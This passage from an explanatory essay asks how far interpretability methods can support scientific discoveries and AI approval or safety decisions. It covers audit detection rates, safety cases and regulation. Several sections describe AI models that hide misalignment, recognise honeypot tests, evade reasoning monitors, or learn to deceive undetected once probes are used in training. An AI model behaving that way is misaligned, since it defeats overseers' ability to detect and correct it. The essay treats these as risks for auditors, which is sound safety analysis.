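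All these matches are rediscoveries, since the concepts came from a database. Simon and Zou then looked at apparent mistakes, where a feature was active on a protein without the expected annotation. Two features pointed to missing labels, one for a Nudix box, a short pattern that binds metal, and the other for a type of protein-cutting enzyme. Simon and Zou used a second database, InterPro, to confirm that both proteins contained the expected element. These are useful corrections to Swiss-Prot, but InterPro already contained the facts. A third feature suggested unrecorded binding sites in bacterial enzymes, which Simon and Zou say need further validation.

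New functional patterns in protein sequences would be valuable because finding them by experiment is slow. According to *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, a leading database of short functional patterns contained only about 350 in 2025. A study of nanobodies (small antibody fragments), *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction*, found features for known sources of heat resistance and for amino acids that nobody had linked to it. Those amino acids remain candidate sources of heat resistance.

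Laboratory data can provide a check outside both the model and the databases. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* examined mutations that change one amino acid. The more positions at which a mutation silenced a feature with a known biological meaning, the more function the protein lost in laboratory tests. The researchers had not used those test results to find the features. The result supports the biological relevance of the features as a group, but it doesn't confirm any particular new pattern.

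### A virus detector in Evo 2

Evo 2 is a model of DNA from the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California. Its developers trained it on 9 trillion letters of DNA (*Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, 2026). Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2* describes an SAE trained on one layer of the smaller, 7-billion-parameter version. The SAE's features matched stretches of DNA that code for proteins, common shapes in the resulting proteins, and prophages, which are viruses that have inserted their DNA into a bacterium's genome. These are rediscoveries too. Goodfire's announcement gives examples but no count of matching features and no comparison with neurons.

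Outside researchers have tested the prophage feature. Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues (2026), in *LAMBDA*, ran it on 80 bacterial genomes with 386 verified prophages. In some genomes, it was active in the right places. In others, it was noisy or active in places with no known prophage. They scored detection on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect:

- The SAE feature scored 0.636.
- A classifier trained on Evo 2's activations scored 0.680.
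- The best conventional tool scored about 0.79.

The feature performed well given that it was learned without labelled prophages, but it adds little for a biologist who already has the conventional tool. Prophages are another known concept for which a simpler method works better.

*LAMBDA* also shows that apparent mistakes rarely turn out to be missing annotations. Lindsey and colleagues used classifiers built on several DNA models to find 305 possible prophages absent from the verified list, then reviewed each by hand. They judged 22 to be likely viruses and another 92 to be possible ones. Many of the rest seemed to be other kinds of mobile DNA. Simon and Zou's confirmed cases are encouraging, but they don't show how often such leads would be right.

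### The Alzheimer's biomarker

Goodfire and Prima Mente, a company that develops tests for brain diseases, make the boldest claim of a new finding. Prima Mente's 7-billion-parameter model, Pleiades, analyses DNA fragments in the blood and their methylation, the chemical marks that help control genes. The company trained a classifier on the model's activations to detect Alzheimer's disease, using blood from 81 people, about half of whom had a diagnosis.

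Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (2026) describes how researchers looked for what the classifier relied on. Linear probes showed that Pleiades' activations contained information about both methylation and fragment length. The researchers then trained an SAE and used derivatives to estimate how much each feature contributed to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length, although the researchers had expected methylation to matter most.

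They next built a simple classifier that used neither Pleiades nor the SAE. They calculated seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidate features. They kept the 11 chosen most consistently when they resampled the training data, then tested the classifier on 25 people from a separate group called OPTIMA.

| Information used | AUC in the 25 people | 95% confidence interval |
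|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cell types the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

Fragment length did better than the two older kinds of marker, but the intervals overlap widely. The score of 0.78 could reflect anything from a marker barely better than guessing to an excellent one. The full classifier scored 0.51 on a set of Parkinson's patients, no better than chance, which suggests it does not simply detect any brain disease.

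Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length may reflect data collection methods rather than the disease. Its post reports no independent replication, though Goodfire says validation in larger groups is under way. The biomarker is therefore a new hypothesis supported by one small test. The trade publication GEN reports an 89% success rate for Pleiades in detecting early Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease, but that figure is for the whole model, so it does not confirm that fragment length is a good marker.

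It is also unclear how much the SAE contributed. Cancer researchers already used fragment length to detect tumours, so a scientist might have tried it for Alzheimer's without an SAE. The SAE gave researchers a reason to test it sooner. The table compares types of biomarker, but a grade-three test of the SAE would compare methods of finding them, for example by giving another team the same data and only linear probes.

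### Useful hypotheses and faithful explanations

A hypothesis can be true even if it came from a mistaken account of the model. Suppose a feature is active only on the phrase "couldn't believe", but a language model wrongly labels it "mentions surprise". If headlines that mention surprise do get more clicks, a hypothesis based on that label will still pass the test on new headlines, and an editor can use it. But an auditor who concluded from the same label that the model has a general concept of surprise would be wrong.

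In HypotheSAEs, the underlying language model only turned texts into numbers. A separate regression predicted the clicks, so there is no decision by the language model to explain. The 45 successful hypotheses are therefore good evidence about headlines, reviews and speeches, but they don't show how that language model works.

Conversely, a correct explanation of a classifier can be a false lead about the disease. Suppose the clinic that treated most of the Alzheimer's patients stored blood samples for longer, and this broke the DNA into shorter pieces. The classifier's predictions would then depend on fragment length, even though the disease did not cause the difference. This finding would not help a scientist studying Alzheimer's, but a hospital about to buy the classifier would need to know it.

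Simon and Zou used steering to check whether ESM-2 uses one simple pattern, in which the amino acid glycine appears at every third position. When they strengthened the relevant features at one glycine, ESM-2 became more likely to predict another glycine three places later. They did not show a similar effect for more complex concepts such as binding sites, so most of their 2,548 matches show only what the features correlate with.

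Discovery methods are easier to use in an audit when the question is about text that people can read. Peng and colleagues describe a study that used SAEs to find which kinds of answers people preferred in data for training language models. It found, among other things, that people often preferred toxic answers. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applies a similar approach to the answers of finished models, and one of its hypotheses is that Grok-4 asks users for more context far more often than GPT-5 does. An auditor can check either claim by reading and counting answers, without trusting an explanation of the model's activations.

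## Could an approval or safety decision rest on them?

An auditor can claim that a model has a particular problem or that it doesn't. Even an unreliable method can support the first kind of claim, because people can confirm the finding by other means. For example, an NLA prompted a search in which Anthropic found the faulty training examples behind Claude Opus 4.6's replies in the wrong language. Nobody had to trust the NLA after that, because the examples themselves could be checked.

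A claim that a model has no flaws can't be checked this way, because nobody can inspect a flaw the method missed. Its reliability depends on the method's detection rate, the share of real flaws it finds.

Approving a model usually requires claiming that it does not have certain flaws. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic claims that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely" in its models. A hospital that approves a network for reading eye scans likewise assumes that the network does not depend on a misleading cue that nobody has noticed.

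### What a clean result is worth

Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden flaw. Suppose also that the audit method never raises a false alarm and finds 15% of flaws, about as often as agents with an NLA succeeded in Anthropic's auditing game. Of 1,000 such models, 100 have a flaw. The method finds 15 of these, and the other 85 get a clean result, as do the 900 sound models. The chance that a model with a clean result has a flaw is therefore 85/985, or 8.6%.

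In general, if p is the chance of a flaw before the audit and d is the detection rate, the chance after a clean result is

p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

With p at 10%, this gives:

| Detection rate | Chance of a flaw after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 15% | 8.6% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 80% | 2.2% |
| 95% | 0.6% |

When p is small, a clean result multiplies p by roughly 1 − d. A method with a 15% detection rate would lower a 1% chance to about 0.85%, so nearly all of the assessor's confidence would come from whatever justified the original 1% estimate.

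Repeating the audit would help if the runs were independent. If each run had a 15% chance of finding an existing flaw, ten runs would find it about 80% of the time (1 − 0.85¹⁰), and ten clean results would lower the chance of a flaw from 10% to about 2%.

But the runs may all miss a flaw for the same reason. If an SAE has no feature for the relevant concept, searching its features ten times won't help, and an agent that overlooks a clue once may well overlook it again. Suppose a method can detect only a quarter of flaws, and detects each of those in 60% of runs. Its average detection rate is still 15%, but ten runs find only 25% of flaws, and the chance of a flaw after ten clean results is 7.7%. AuditBench gives some reason to expect this pattern, since the agents' success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted a behaviour.

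Combining methods that fail for different reasons should help more. *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, a post on the Alignment Forum, recommends using interpretability alongside other safeguards, such as fine-tuning a model to be more forthcoming and setting honeypots. Honeypots are staged situations that tempt a model to reveal its intentions. A model that recognises a honeypot may behave well in it, so an assessor could use a concept method to check whether the model knew it was being tested before relying on the result. Checking another test in this way is easier than ruling out every flaw with the concept method alone.

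If the method in the example also flagged 5% of sound models, only a quarter of its alarms would be correct, and ten independent runs would flag about 40% of sound models at least once. This many false alarms may be acceptable for presence claims if investigators can check each one quickly, but it is a serious problem if every alarm delays a release by a month.

The *Risk Report* similarly combines four arguments against hidden misalignment. They are based on Anthropic's experience with earlier models, the alignment assessment of the new models, experiments with training designed to produce misaligned models, and the training that the new models received. Individually, the arguments are meant to show that hidden misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and together that it is "very unlikely". This works if they have different weaknesses. But an assessment too weak to reveal a flaw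 in a new model might also have missed it in earlier ones, in which case the first two arguments would fail together.

### What an assessor would need

An assessor would first need error rates, measured on many different flaws that resemble real ones. To be 95% confident that a method finds at least 95% of flaws, researchers would have to see it find 59 out of 59, because a method with a 95% detection rate would do that only about 5% of the time (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048). AuditBench has 14 distinct behaviours, so finding all of them would establish a detection rate of only at least about 81% with the same confidence, and no tool came close to finding them all. Researchers would also need to test many harmless models to measure false alarms.

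Coverage is the share of a model's activity that the method can describe. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the company had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. If so, the features covered about 3% of the concepts, perhaps mostly the common ones. A hidden flaw may involve a rare one. The assessor would also need to know what is in the part of each activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

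The findings have to be stable across training runs of the same SAE, which can produce different features, and across versions of the model, since developers often keep training a model after assessing it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers such changes to the model in the company's own EU risk reports. The company decides at least every six months whether to update the report on its most capable models, and changes in ability from further training can trigger an update. An approval based on concepts would need a similar rule that also requires retesting the dictionary on each new version.

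In a goal it set in February 2026 and later moved to its *Previous goals* page, Anthropic warned that applying interpretability to new models might take longer than their initial release dates allowed. If that happens, an approval committee can wait for the results, approve the model without them, or use results from an earlier version.

Outsiders would need access to the model's weights to check any of this. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a section on external review of its risk reports, including what access reviewers get. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), the company also planned to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments can support evaluators who work inside AI companies. The proposal was to cover the evaluators' funding, their access and how to protect their independence.

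Customers have much less information to base a decision on. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) considers a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for robots that work alongside people. The paper concludes that such a company would benefit from a safety argument for the AI model itself, which the company could include in the safety argument for its robots, but that leading AI developers don't supply one.

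The computing required also limits what an assessor can ask for. *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a monitoring system in which classifiers check a model's activations at every token it writes and pass possible problems to automated investigators. The system adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it monitors. Writing an NLA description for every token would take far more, so an assessor would have to choose which tokens to have described.

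An assessor also has to ask whether the developer used the method during training. If a developer penalises a model whenever a probe detects deception, the model may become honest, or it may go on deceiving people in ways the probe doesn't detect. The probe will detect less deception in both cases, and its earlier error rates no longer apply. Choosing the version with the best probe results from several training runs has a similar but weaker effect. Developers can reduce the problem by keeping at least one method out of training and using it only for the final audit. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI recommends a related precaution, which is to withhold a model's written reasoning from the automated graders that score its answers during training, so that the model doesn't learn to write reasoning that hides its misbehaviour.

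Finally, the person who signs the approval has to understand the evidence. Barrett and colleagues propose that decision-makers write a short argument for why their understanding is sufficient, backed by evidence that they can explain the safety argument, reason with it, use it to make predictions, challenge it and revise it. The decision-makers would also have to list what they don't understand and say whether it matters. Barrett and colleagues have designed tests of these abilities but have not yet given them to anyone.

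Their proposal also covers simplifications that are false but "true enough" for the decision, and a feature's label is an example. If a feature labelled "parental leave" stays inactive for fathers who took leave, the label may still be true enough for an engineer deciding what to investigate next, but it isn't for an employer who wants to rule out discrimination.

### What the rules ask for

The EU AI Act requires transparency without specifying how to achieve it. Article 13 requires providers to design high-risk systems, such as those for screening job applicants, so that the organisations using them can interpret their output. Article 14 requires human oversight by people who can interpret the output correctly and know the risk of relying on it too much. It mentions available "interpretation tools and methods" only as an example of what these people can take into account. Article 86 gives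 people affected by certain decisions a right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

These duties don't necessarily require anyone to look inside a network. An employer might satisfy Article 86 by explaining that software ranked the applications and that a missing qualification put the candidate's near the bottom. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, so it will be some time before enforcement shows which explanations regulators accept.

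The US Food and Drug Administration published *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* in 2024 with its Canadian and British counterparts. These non-binding principles advise manufacturers to communicate a device's intended use, performance and limitations, and its logic when that is available. A manufacturer can follow them without a concept method, for example by reporting how accurate the device is for different groups of patients.

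Some laws require reasons for individual decisions. Amodei gives the example of mortgage assessments, where he says this requirement prevents lenders from using opaque models. Concept methods may not remove this obstacle, because a lender needs the actual reason for a refusal and a feature's label may not give it. A concept bottleneck model is a better candidate because it bases its answer on named values, though leakage is still a risk.

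Developers of general-purpose models write their own frameworks, partly to meet legal requirements. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* in response to California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. It covers severe risks, such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI relies on evaluations, attempts by experts to break the safeguards, outside advice and monitoring after release. The framework does not mention interpretability.

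This gap matters because the same framework describes models for which these tests would be less reliable. On its three-tier scale for loss of control, a model in the second tier can evade many kinds of evaluation, including monitoring of its written reasoning. In the third tier, monitoring can't reliably determine whether the model is evading human control. At those levels, a developer would have good reason to want evidence from the model's activations.

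As a precaution, OpenAI has also treated models as having reached a dangerous level of ability when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. If a developer applied the same rule to hidden flaws, a clean result from a method with a 15% detection rate would make almost no difference, because the remaining 8.6% chance of a flaw would still be too high to rule one out.

Anthropic came closer to requiring concept methods. Its 2025 policy, quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), called for an "affirmative case" that identifies the main risks from models with misaligned goals and explains how the company has reduced them to acceptable levels. In February 2026 it set a more specific goal, which included using interpretability in its alignment assessments and aiming for "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone". It was highly confident that it could achieve the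 other parts of the goal, but only moderately confident about interpretability.

Anthropic retired the goal in October 2026 while it reconsidered which goals are most effective for alignment. It reported that interpretability had become an important part of its assessments and that all its recent system cards included evidence from it, but did not report whether this evidence had added anything to behavioural tests. The main way to estimate a detection rate is to test safety arguments on deliberately misaligned models, and Anthropic admitted that it had done this less extensively than it had intended.

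The EU and US documents and OpenAI's framework do not mention CAVs, SAEs or concept bottleneck models. Anthropic's retired goal mentioned interpretability in general but did not specify a method or an error rate.

### Safety cases

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers use them to explain why a model is safe enough to develop or release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) announced that the company had introduced safety cases and that a model must now pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and again before release.

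A safety case shows what each piece of evidence is supposed to prove, so it could make good use of concept methods. If a developer claims that a model has no hidden objective because an audit found none, a reviewer can ask what share of planted objectives the same audit finds. If it finds 15%, the developer has to rely on other arguments. Concept methods are better able to support a narrower claim, such as that an investigation traced one known fault to its cause.

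AI safety cases are not yet as rigorous as those for aircraft. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star" and says the unexpected complexity of more capable models makes it hard to match the standards of aviation or nuclear power. Barrett and colleagues likewise note that going from everyday reliability to aviation's level requires a massive increase in evidence.

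OpenAI recommends that developers track whether models recognise tests and set thresholds that block further progress. A concept method could directly inform this rule. But a threshold needs a stable measurement, and the measured rate of test awareness for Opus 4.6 depended on the definition of awareness. A developer would have to set the definition and the error rates before seeing the results.

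### Anthropic's aim for 2027

In his 2025 essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. In the longer term, he hoped for a kind of brain scan for AI models that would be highly likely to find many kinds of problem, such as a tendency to deceive people or weaknesses that let users get around a model's refusals. He was willing to bet strongly that this would exist within five to ten years, but worried that very powerful AI might arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027.

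Amodei did not define "most" or list the problems to be detected. Read literally, the aim would be met by a method that found just over half of them. In the earlier example, a clean result from such a method would lower the chance of a flaw from 10% to about 5%. That would be a great improvement on current methods, but it would not be enough on its own to support a claim that the flaw is absent.

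He also opposed making such scans compulsory at that stage, because it was not clear what a law should require. He suggested requiring companies to disclose their safety practices instead, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. Current rules do not include concept methods, which is consistent with that advice. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* warns that governments may face difficult choices if capable models arrive years before anyone can reliably understand them.

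By December 2026, Anthropic had not published a detection rate that would meet the aim, and none of the five goals left on its roadmap in October concerned interpretability. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the company's interpretability team has shifted its focus from fully understanding models by decomposing them into interpretable parts to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team now concentrates on detecting misaligned behaviour that a model does not put into words, tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour, and basic research on how models think and generalise.

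Tracing causes produces claims that something is present in the model, and other evidence can confirm them. Monitoring still depends on a detection rate, but a monitor that misses many cases can be useful if the developer has other safeguards and doesn't treat a lack of alerts as proof that nothing is wrong.

The change came partly because simpler monitoring may be getting less reliable. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If more of a model's reasoning stays in its activations, people who only read its output will miss more problems, so even an imperfect method of reading activations becomes more valuable.

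Google DeepMind's team has made a similar change. The talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes choosing tasks that researchers can test on today's models and that stand in for important safety problems. Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of the studies that influenced the speaker.
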